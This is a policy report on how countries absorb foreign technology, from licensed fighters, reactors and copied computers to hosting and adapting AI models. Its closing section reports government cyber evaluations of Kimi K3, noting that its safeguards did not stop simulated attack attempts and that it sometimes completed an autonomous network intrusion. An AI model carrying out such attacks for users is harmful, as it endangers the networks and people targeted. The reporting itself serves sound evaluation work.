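For use capability, the case for education is at least as strong as the case for research. A country with well-educated workers probably gets good value from foreign models even if it does little AI research. In-house research matters more for adaptation and production. *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity* (Criscuolo and Narula, 2008) gives a theoretical reason for this. It argues that a country far behind the frontier gains knowledge mostly by absorbing it from trade and foreign investors, but that as the country catches up, outside knowledge becomes more complex and it has to create more of its own.

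The productivity studies measure research by the industries that use a technology, whereas governments debate research on the technology itself. When a Finnish paper mill buys a control computer, Griffith and colleagues' data include the mill's research on paper, not Finland's research on computers. The equivalent for AI is a hospital's trials of automated diagnosis, or a shipyard's tests of which design tasks a model can do. The studies therefore support spending on research in the industries that use AI, but they give very little support to the claim that a country must train its own frontier model to use foreign ones well.

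The manufacturers in these studies closed roughly a tenth of their gap in a year, but that speed does not apply to AI, where open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developers of open models can catch up so fast partly because they already do a great deal of research, and partly because they can test a rival's product the day it appears and sometimes distil it.

The car industry is the closest parallel for a country that hopes to learn to build AI models. Knowledge in that industry spread through workers and suppliers, but buyers of foreign AI seldom get that kind of contact with its developers.

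## What licensed production taught its recipients

Buyers of fighters and power stations have often had much closer contact with the makers than buyers of AI do. Under *licensed production*, a company builds a foreign design in its own factories, with the owner's drawings and help. Japan built American fighters this way, India built Soviet and Russian ones, and South Korea built American reactors. In computing, the Soviet Union instead copied an American design without a licence, and Brazil kept foreign microcomputers out so that local firms could supply the market. How much each country learned depended partly on what the foreigners handed over and partly on what its own engineers were designing at the time.

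### Japan's American fighters

In 1955 Japan chose the F-86 as the first American jet fighter it would build under licence. Japanese firms went on to build the F-104 and the F-4, and in 1977 the government signed an agreement to build the F-15, the most advanced fighter then in service. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history published by RAND, describes what these licences taught. McDonnell-Douglas, which designed the F-15, trained many Japanese technicians at its St. Louis plant and at one point had 40 experts stationed at Japanese companies. The Japanese learned how to make the parts, how to manage the work and what the finished design looked like, but not how to design a fighter. A licensee arrives after the design is finished, and designers learn to weigh one feature against another through years of trial and error.

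The United States also supplied the most sensitive components as sealed units, which the Japanese installed without learning how to make them. These included the hot core of the engine and the whole electronic warfare system. The list shrank a little over time, as Japanese officials asked for more technology at annual meetings with the Pentagon and often got it, including methods for making *composites*, light structures of carbon fibre and resin.

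While building aircraft under licence, Japan also designed its own, mostly in small steps. The T-1 trainer of 1958 closely followed the F-86. The supersonic T-2 trainer flew in 1971, and Mitsubishi then turned it into the F-1 attack fighter, which flew in 1977 with a British-French engine and mostly foreign electronics. The F-1 was a poor fighter. Air force pilots reportedly called it a training aircraft for industry, and Mitsubishi saw it in roughly the same way.

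In the 1980s Japanese engineers practised *system integration*, making radar, computers, weapons and controls work together in one aircraft. They fitted 47 new items to the old F-4, most of them proven American equipment, and put Japanese electronics into an American helicopter. They also designed the T-4 trainer, which was almost entirely Japanese, including the engine, and finished it on schedule and within budget.

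This preparation was cheap. Lorell lists eight government research programmes on fighter technology between 1973 and 1989, with total budgets of ¥17.9 billion, or very roughly $90–125 million. By comparison, four European countries expected to spend $12 billion over ten years on a single new fighter. But the Japanese total excludes the cost of developing the aircraft themselves, and it paid for a credible proposal rather than a finished fighter.

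The skills were also fairly specific. When American congressional investigators looked at whether building the F-15 had helped Japanese firms win work on airliners, they found that only ten of the 40 major Japanese contractors on the F-15 supplied closely related parts to Boeing or Douglas. But nearly all the companies competing to equip an all-Japanese fighter cited experience from the F-15 or an earlier licence.

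In 1985 the Japanese defence agency's research institute reported that industry could develop a first-line fighter, except for the engine. American officials did not want Japan to have an independent arms industry, and after two years of pressure Japan agreed to modify the American F-16 instead. American officials then disagreed over how much F-16 data to share. The Pentagon wanted to hand over all of it so that Japan would have less reason to design its own technology. Congress and the Commerce Department feared helping a commercial rival and tried to hold data back, which encouraged Japanese engineers to do more of the design themselves. They developed their own flight-control software and a composite wing, and the aircraft, later named the F-2, became almost a new design. Lorell concludes that the F-2 brought Japan into the small group of countries that develop advanced fighters.

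Japan has still kept buying fighters abroad. It later chose the American F-35A, and Defense Industry Daily's *Japan's Next F-X Fighters* reports that stealth seemed to outweigh every other consideration. In December 2022 it agreed to develop its next fighter with Britain and Italy, for service by 2035 (The Diplomat, 2022). Japan is now, 67 years after the first licence, a full partner in designing a fighter but does not design one alone. That is a respectable result, because Britain gave up developing first-line fighters alone in the 1960s.

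### India's Russian fighters

India began building Soviet MiG-21s under licence in the 1960s. In 2000, as those aircraft neared retirement, it agreed with Russia to build 140 Su-30MKI fighters at the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics (HAL). *Licence production of Su-30 MKI aircraft* (2014), by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), is the most detailed account of what followed.

Under the four-phase plan, HAL would first test and finish complete Russian aircraft, then assemble large sections, then make everything except the fuselage, and finally build the airframe from raw materials. Russia promised the technology to produce, test and operate the aircraft, its engines and its equipment, but did not promise to teach anyone to design them.

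Even the promised transfer went badly. The licence documents arrived 30 months late on average, and Russia then sent 26,140 amendments to the drawings, partly because it was still developing the aircraft. HAL had to scrap or rework parts it had already made. In 2006 the defence ministry, short of fighters, brought the final delivery forward by three years, which meant HAL would build 60 aircraft from raw materials instead of 114. By March 2013 it had delivered five of the 36 due by then. It had also made twelve of the 106 engines due from the two production stages with the most Indian content.

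Building at home also cost more. Oneindia's *Sukhoi cost escalation irks CAG* (2006) reported that the auditor had found Indian-built Sukhois more expensive than imported ones. The gap later became large. In 2014–15 an aircraft imported whole cost 2.7 billion rupees, while one that HAL built from raw materials cost 4.2 billion, according to an official report that The Hindu cited. HAL also needed two to three times as many hours of work as the Russians.

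India did design fighters of its own. Lorell calls the first, the HF-24 Marut of the 1960s, disappointing despite considerable help from a German team. Two decades later, India was still seeking French and American help with the next, now called the Tejas. That gap was about as long as the one that cost Britain much of its skill in designing submarines. An Indian government laboratory tried to develop an engine for the Tejas, the Kaveri. *Report No. 16 of 2010-11 (Air Force and Navy)*, by India's auditor, the CAG, found that the laboratory started with little of the expertise it needed and ran over schedule and budget. The Tejas flies with an American General Electric engine. HAL was then late in building a line to produce eight Tejas a year, according to Oneindia's *CAG report bangs ADA & HAL*.

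After half a century of licensed production, India can assemble a heavy fighter and has designed a light one, the Tejas. It still buys the Tejas's engine abroad, and the engine is the part that both Japan and India found hardest.

### South Korea's American reactors

Foreign companies built South Korea's first three nuclear units. Korean firms then took over construction, but foreign companies still supplied the reactors, the turbines and most of the engineering. In 1987 the state electricity company, KEPCO, held a competition for a standard national design. Combustion Engineering, an American firm, won with its System 80 reactor by agreeing to full technology transfer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market*.

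The agreement went further than the fighter licences. NS Energy, a trade publication, describes a ten-year programme, renewed in 1997 for another ten years, that covered design and engineering methods, manufacturing and a broad range of research. Korean companies practised on Yonggwang 3 and 4, the first units under the agreement, where they acted as main contractors for the first time. Their engineers then adapted System 80 into a national standard, the OPR-1000, and the country built twelve reactors to that design. They enlarged it into the APR-1400, which the Korean safety regulator certified in 2003 and the American regulator certified later, according to World Nuclear News' *Korean reactor design certified for use in USA*. In December 2009 a group led by KEPCO sold APR-1400 reactors to the United Arab Emirates.

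South Korea went on buying components for years. Ten years after the transfer began, Stoiber (1997), in *Proposed Reactor Export Licenses to Combustion Engineering, Inc*, asked the American nuclear regulator to consider exports of major components for four Korean units. Westinghouse was a member of the group that later sold reactors to the Emirates, and by then it owned the System 80 design.

Westinghouse still had a claim on the Korean design. World Nuclear News' *KHNP aims for global markets* reported that Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), which owns South Korea's reactors, planned to export fully domestic plants after 2016, but first needed more development at home and a new relationship with Westinghouse. In October 2022 Westinghouse sued in an American court, arguing that KHNP's APR-1400 reactor contained its technology and could not be exported without American permission. A judge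 dismissed the case in 2023, and the companies settled in January 2025 on confidential terms. South Korean newspapers later reported that the settlement requires payments to Westinghouse for each exported reactor. South Korea had learned to design and build reactors but was not free to sell them wherever it liked.

### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In the mid-1960s several Soviet institutes built computers to their own designs, and the machines could not run one another's programs. IBM had just introduced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same software, and the Soviet government wanted a similar family. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes the choice in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Officials considered buying licences from ICL in Britain or Siemens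 in West Germany, which sold similar machines, but never found the foreign currency. At the end of 1969 they settled on copying IBM without a licence, partly because far more documentation was available, including translated IBM manuals already sold in Soviet bookshops.

The Soviet Union and several Eastern European countries made the copies, called Ryad. The best contemporary assessment is the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), although the agency was observing a rival from outside. It found that copying made choosing a design much less risky and made a large stock of Western application programs usable. But adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

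The CIA's analysts gave several reasons why Soviet programmers had difficulty adapting IBM's software. IBM had written microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, for its own circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so engineers had to write new microcode for each model. Young programmers disliked the tedious work of translating other people's software. IBM had learned to combine and test large systems by doing it, and those skills were hard to acquire from reading. Soviet programmers made no significant improvements to the software they copied, and the analysts thought this was partly because they did not fully understand why IBM had structured it that way.

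Published documents could also mislead. Enthusiastic writing by Western engineers about circuit boards with many layers reached Moscow, and the Soviet ES-1050 used boards with twelve. American designers seldom used more than four for that many components, because each extra layer raised the share of faulty boards, but word of this problem apparently did not reach Moscow.

The CIA's earlier report, *Soviet Ryad Computer Program*, found the programme at least three years behind schedule. The 1980 study put Soviet general-purpose computers about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It expected the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s to be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years.

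Critics blame the decision for ending a strong national tradition of computer design. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* recounts the personal and technical struggles around it. By 1980 Ryad made up essentially all general-purpose computing effort in the Soviet Union and its allies, so the decision did displace native designs in ordinary offices and factories. But original designs for science and defence continued in parallel, as Prokhorov (2026) describes in *System software history in the USSR and in the world*.

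Levin replies that the rivals had little to offer ordinary users because nobody in the country had seriously tried to write a complete set of system software. That is a strong point, since a bank has little use for a computer without software, but he was defending his own project. Nobody can know how far the native machines would have got with the same money, and the growing lag had other causes, such as weak microchip production. The clearest evidence against copying is that it saved so little time on the operating systems, which were one of the main reasons for doing it.

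### Brazil's protected computers

Brazil sought technological autonomy by making its own small computers instead of buying them from abroad. From 1977 its military government protected national manufacturers by closing that market to foreign companies, although IBM and Burroughs could still produce large machines in Brazil. In practice, Brazilian firms took apart American designs, first 8-bit machines and then the IBM PC, and produced their own versions.

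Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated what this cost buyers. They collected the prices of 513 models of Brazilian computer from a São Paulo newspaper between October 1984 and July 1992. They then used *hedonic regression*, a statistical method that splits a product's price into prices for its features, such as memory, disk space and processor type. This let them compare a Brazilian computer with an American one of the same quality, even if no identical model existed.

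A comparable computer cost 70 to 100 per cent more in Brazil, and Brazilian machines trailed the best international combination of price and performance by three to five years. Quality-adjusted prices fell quickly in Brazil too, but the gap generally widened between 1984 and 1990. (The estimates for individual years vary. The premium was about 87 per cent in 1984 but only 27 per cent in 1988, when, the paper warns, exchange-rate policy distorted the comparison.)

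Their estimate of the loss to buyers follows from a short formula, written here with simpler symbols:

loss = *S* × *k* × (1 + ½*ek*)

In 1984, buyers spent $126.5 million on Brazilian computers and would have saved 46.6% of the price by paying American prices. An earlier version of Luzio and Greenstein (1995) assumed that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.5%. On that assumption, buyers lost almost $80 million that year, including the value of the purchases they gave up because of higher prices. Over five years, the estimated losses came to about a third of spending, which the published article reduced to nearly a fifth. Both estimates leave out the profits that Brazilian firms made from protection, which offset part of the loss to the country as a whole. They also leave out any harm to industries that needed good computers, which might have been larger than the losses they count.

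Many buyers evaded the rules by buying smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65 per cent of the market in 1991. Inspectors could easily check large companies and public bodies, so these could not buy smuggled machines and bore most of the burden of the rules.

President Collor, who had promised to end protection, took office in 1990. In dollar terms, quality-adjusted prices had been falling by about 4.6 per cent a quarter and now fell by 15 per cent. That exaggerates the change, because the currency was moving sharply. In inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency, the rate of decline rose only from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. Many of the industry's engineers lost their jobs, and many of the others ended up in sales jobs at joint ventures with multinational companies.

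The article *Uma avaliação da reserva de mercado na indústria brasileira de computadores* rejects the claim that protectionist intervention is bound to be inefficient. Brazil's version was unusually hard on its own firms because the law made computer makers buy local components, which cost two to five times the international price. Protecting only finished computers might have left Brazil with more lasting capability.

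### Why some countries learned more

Japan and South Korea learned to design the kinds of products they had once built to foreign drawings. In both countries, the firms that built the foreign products were also designing their own. Mitsubishi tested models of its planned fighter in wind tunnels at Nagoya, near its F-15 production line. In India, the staff of HAL's factories learned from licensed production, while one government agency designed the Tejas and another designed its engine. This fits the earlier finding that companies gain more from foreign technology when they do their own research, and suggests that it matters which organisation does the research.

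Differences within a single programme are better evidence than differences between countries, because fewer other things vary. East Germany and the Soviet Union copied the same IBM family with much the same documents. The East German ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. CIA analysts attributed the East German machine's quality to skills and fabrication methods built up on earlier computers. Japan offers a similar contrast. It combined access to American composites with its own research and developed a wing that American officials wanted access to. But the United States withheld the core of the F-15's engine, and in 1985 the engine was still the one part of a fighter that Japan did not expect to develop.

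Japan's fighters and South Korea's reactors are not a fair sample of licensed production, because people study them for the domestic designs that followed. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway helped to produce the F-16, and none of them has developed a fighter since. The apparent result also depends on the date of the assessment. China built thousands of fighters copied or adapted from Soviet designs, but by Lorell's account, none of its own projects had put an aircraft into production by the mid-1980s. It now flies its own stealth fighter, the J-20. Japan and South Korea were also becoming leading manufacturers in many industries during their licensed production, so their engineers might have caught up without the licences, only more slowly.

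Not every buyer wanted to learn. The four European countries wanted F-16s and got them. India wanted both aircraft and know-how, and chose aircraft when the two conflicted. By March 2013 HAL had delivered 81 Su-30MKIs, one more than the original timetable required, but it had imported far more of the work than planned. Moscow wanted many computers that could share programs. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judges the resulting Ryad machines backward by Western standards but of considerable economic importance, so they partly met Moscow's goal. Brazil wanted autonomy and got little of it for the money it spent.

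How fast a technology changes may explain as much as any policy. A reactor design from the 1980s was still good enough to export, with improvements, more than twenty years later, so South Korea had time to finish learning before its knowledge went out of date. Soviet and Brazilian engineers were trying to catch up in computers, where a delay of a few years left them with a product that buyers elsewhere no longer wanted. In the catch-up equation, the frontier moved slowly for reactors and quickly for computers. But we cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of foreign help using these five cases, because the two countries that pursued the faster-moving technology also had no foreign supplier teaching them.

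### How hosting an AI model differs

A country that hosts a foreign AI model gets much less than India got from Russia under the Sukhoi programme. Even in the first phase, when HAL only tested and finished complete aircraft, India owned the aircraft. A hosting country usually owns all or part of the building, while the developer keeps the model.

| What the recipient gets | Licensed fighter or reactor | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted closed model |
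|---|---|---|---|
| The finished design | Yes, except for sealed parts | Yes | No |
| Production methods | Yes | Some, if the developer publishes them | No |
| Teaching by the supplier's engineers | Yes | No | Only in running the data centre |
| The reasons behind the design | Seldom; South Korea's agreement covered design methods | Some, in technical reports | No |
| Use after the supplier withdraws | Until foreign parts run out | Yes, of the same version | No |

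The more basic difference is that AI models have no production line. Japanese workers learned by building one F-15 after another, but the skilled work of making a model happens once, during training, and every later copy is a copied file. Even a country that bought a frontier model's weights outright would learn nothing about how to make a model by running them on ten thousand machines. The closest AI equivalent of licensed production would be a developer handing over its training code and data recipe, then sending engineers to supervise a training run in the customer's country. American developers do not offer this. OpenAI's programme for national partners, for example, keeps the weights closed. If a developer did offer it, the fighter licences suggest that the customer would learn to repeat that run but would still need projects of its own to learn to design the next one.

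Downloading an open-weight model is more like the Soviet effort to copy IBM computers from their manuals. Soviet engineers had the finished design and much of the documentation, but not the experience of developing it. AI is much easier to copy, however. IBM's microcode was useless on Soviet circuits, whereas a model's weights will run on most sufficiently large AI systems with some adjustment. A team that can already train models can also improve its own by distilling a stronger one, which means training on its outputs, while engineers could not learn to build an F-15 by observing it in flight. Distillation is partly why open models trail closed ones by months, while Soviet computers trailed IBM's by years.

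AI changes so quickly that the historical examples look too optimistic for countries that start without such a team. South Korea exported its first large reactors 22 years after the transfer agreement, and Japan took 30 years to get from the F-86 to a credible plan for a national fighter. An AI transfer programme on that timescale would teach methods that the leading laboratories had abandoned long before it ended. Some skills, such as keeping a large cluster running, would last, but the rest would need constant updating from a supplier that was still willing to teach.

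Suppliers also have reasons not to teach their methods. Combustion Engineering agreed to do so because it was competing for an order that was likely to lead to a long series of reactors, and the owner of its design later ended up in court against the South Korean recipient. An AI developer asked for the same terms would know about that dispute. It would also have a weaker incentive to agree, because most countries offer much smaller orders than South Korea offered a reactor builder. A country that builds on another developer's weights may face a similar dispute over rights, since a national model based on Meta's Llama remains subject to Meta's licence however much local engineers change it.

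## What countries have gained from hosting and adapting AI models

Governments have been buying, hosting and adapting AI models for about three years, long enough to compare their results with the older evidence from fighters and reactors. CNAS's index of government-backed national AI projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026, according to its report *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Some countries without a frontier developer are now among the world's heaviest users of AI, and several have trained respectable models of their own. So far, there is little sign that heavy use leads to training such models.

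### Whether heavy users become builders

Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI at the end of 2025, the highest share in the world, with Singapore just behind. By Microsoft's count, neither country had a model in the world's top 200, which suggests that heavy use does not teach a country to build models.

That comparison is crude, because both countries are small and mass use of AI is recent. But the order of events in the UAE also doesn't fit the theory. A state institute in Abu Dhabi released its most competitive model in 2023, probably before most residents had used AI.

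In Abu Dhabi, heavier use of AI has mostly meant more business with American suppliers. The emirate wants to run the first fully AI-based government by 2027. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for its government AI cloud. Oracle runs the cloud on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Deloitte is helping to introduce it. The budget comes to almost $900,000 a chip, while Leicht's estimate for a frontier project works out at about $95,000 a chip, including the data centre. Most of the budget must therefore pay for other things, presumably software and reorganising government offices. Ding's theory supports that spending, since he thinks countries gain most from learning to apply a technology widely.

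In November 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, as Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a stake in a $20–30 billion financing round. Unlike a subscriber, a shareholder gets part of the profit from the models it uses, but owning shares does not give it the ability to train a model.

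### Who controls Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. The table's division of work comes from Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*, and its information on who owns and uses the chips comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026).

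| Part of the project | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Buildings and infrastructure | G42, an Emirati AI company |
| Ownership of the chips | Probably G42 |
| Running the data centre | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Supplying chips and network security | Nvidia and Cisco |
| Using the computing power | OpenAI |
| Allowing the chips to leave America | The United States government |

The Emirati state effectively owns G42, because the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser, controls it. Its engineers are learning to build very large AI data centres, a scarce and valuable skill. The first two buildings, for 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). But American companies run the machines inside, and engineers don't learn to train models by keeping a building powered and cool.

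The UAE will have plenty of chips, but Emirati researchers may lack permission to use them. Epoch AI expects the UAE campus to have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028. South Korea's SK Telecom trained its national model on at most 1,536 chips of similar speed, less than a thousandth of that. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is reserved for big American cloud companies and other approved providers.

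G42 negotiated a share of the chips for itself, but the terms have changed repeatedly. The original deal allowed imports of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. By July 2025 American officials were discussing whether to cut off G42's direct supply, the Wall Street Journal reported in a passage reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Washington later approved chips for G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish those requirements.

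In July 2026 the United States allowed Emirati AI companies to buy chips in return for the UAE's help in the war with Iran (The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*). But G42 has to become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). If it complies, the UAE will have secured chips for its national champion, but the company will no longer be Emirati.

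The UAE had already accepted other conditions, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hosting has also brought military risk. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread later phases of the project across the country and are considering putting some underground.

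In exchange, the UAE gets a great deal of computing power within its borders. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. If OpenAI left, it would take its weights with it, but any chips G42 owned could run a downloaded model instead. That fallback is the UAE's most lasting gain from hosting, and it depends on G42 remaining Emirati and free to choose what its chips run.

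### How much national projects rely on foreign partners

The UAE's reliance on American companies is typical. CNAS published the first version of its index in April 2026, with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to one of its compilers in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. In the August update, which covers the period to June 2026, CNAS found that more than three-fifths of the projects name at least one foreign partner. American companies take part in four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the data-centre and computing projects.

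The share of projects with no declared foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the two versions. These figures probably overstate the projects' independence, because a government can choose not to declare its suppliers as partners and still run everything on Nvidia chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

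The products on sale also limit what buyers learn. Nvidia offers governments complete "AI factories", some of which it can deliver in as little as 90 days, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that it had led or supported them in 25 countries. The selling point is that the customer does not have to choose the parts and make them work together. But joining thousands of chips into one working system is one of the skills a country needs to train large models, so a government that buys a finished system misses a chance to learn it. The purchase may still be sensible if the country only wants to run models.

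Many of these efforts are small. Forty per cent of the countries in the index back a single project, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, which includes both planned and actual spending. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national efforts have neither clear funding nor enough technical expertise.

Most governments that want a national model adapt a foreign one. Three-fifths of the foreign models they start from are American, but Alibaba's Qwen is now used in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE, according to CNAS. The UAE's use of Qwen shows that a promise to cut ties with China does little to restrict the use of Chinese models, which anyone can download without asking the maker.

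### Four attempts to train a model at home

Between a third and two-fifths of the projects in the index train their models from scratch. The best known include Falcon in the UAE, Apertus in Switzerland, A.X K1 in South Korea and the French company Mistral's models.

Their budgets are hard to compare. SK Telecom bought its own chips and has not published what A.X K1 cost. Apertus ran on a public supercomputer. Mistral is a private company that raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML. The amount of computation is a fairer yardstick, and a standard rule of thumb estimates it:

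training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. For each token, each of these parameters takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. If it went through its 10 trillion training tokens once, it needed about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what its chips could have done in 73 days at full rated speed.

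| Model | Released | Chips | Estimated operations | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | September 2023 | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 18% of GPT-4 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10% of GPT-5 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | About 3,000 Nvidia H200 | Not published | – |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | December 2025 | 1,024, then 1,536 Nvidia H200 | 2 × 10^24 | 3% of GPT-5 |
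| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | Not published | 5.8 × 10^24 | 9% of GPT-5 |

The figures for Kimi K2.5 and the OpenAI models are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

Falcon shows how quickly a good position can be lost. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud. On release, the model led a widely used ranking of open models, and the institute placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute's next general models were much smaller, and the largest in the Falcon 3 family, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters. This may have been a sensible choice because small models are cheaper to run, but the institute was no longer trying to match the leaders.

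Apertus and Kimi K2.5 are a more useful comparison because they took about the same amount of computation to train. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, released five months earlier. Apertus is far less capable. CNAS judges that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier.

Some of the difference between the Swiss model and Kimi K2.5 was deliberate. The Swiss team left out material whose owners had objected and, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, released the model's weights, data and training code. Kimi K2.5 also uses only a small part of its parameters at a time, so it could be trained on far more text with the same computation. Design choices like that come from experience and many trial runs. Buying the Swiss team more chips would probably have closed only part of the gap.

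A model weaker than the frontier can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton keeps its documents private and loses little by not using a frontier model, because translation doesn't need one.

The purpose of South Korea's AI programme is to have teams train models from scratch. The science ministry chose several teams to compete, and in January 2026 it dropped the one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that the team's model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Requiring teams to train from scratch lowers model quality somewhat in the short term, but it makes them practise the work a country would need if foreign weights became unavailable.

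This kind of practice is fairly cheap. Training A.X K1 used at most 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, probably by more than the cost of the final run. Even so, a government worried that its engineers will forget how to train models could pay for a run like this every year for a small fraction of the price of a frontier project.

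Mistral is the most commercially successful of the four, and its history suggests that countries may also gain from hosting foreign research laboratories. Its founders learned to train large models while working in Paris for Meta and Google DeepMind, then took that knowledge to their own company, much as workers in China carried know-how between carmakers. France had also educated them well, and one company is weak evidence. But foreign research laboratories employ local people to do skilled work, which foreign data centres mostly do not. A government negotiating over sites and electricity for a data centre could also ask for a research laboratory.

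### How far open-weight models trail

For a country that downloads its models, the lag behind the frontier depends on what others release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to run Chinese weights therefore roughly doubles its lag, from about three months to six.

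The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind while it remained unchanged. A ministry that takes three months to test and install each new model would be about five months behind when it finished, and would fall further behind until the next upgrade.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar, including Epoch AI's average of four months. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When a closed model can complete a 12-hour task half the time, an open one can complete a seven-hour task at the same rate, which is longer than most tasks an office worker would delegate.

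The choice of test affects the measured gap more than these similar figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was made.

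The American government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up (reported in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Raschka, however, put the same model 95 days behind.

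Over a longer period the lag has been fairly stable. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In the catch-up equation, China has behaved like a follower that stays about the same distance behind a very fast-moving frontier. But China has dozens of developers doing their own research, so its record provides little evidence about how a country with none would do.

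### What the Kimi K3 tests mean for a state that relies on downloads

In computer security, where a lag does the most harm, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) ran two tests on Kimi K3, with results published in full in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The other test is the simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

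| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Its one completed attack on a simulated network means that anyone with the weights and enough chips can now sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without further human help. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

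The comparison exaggerates what most foreign customers would lose by using Kimi K3. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions refuse much of this work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A security team abroad without special permission from an American developer might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

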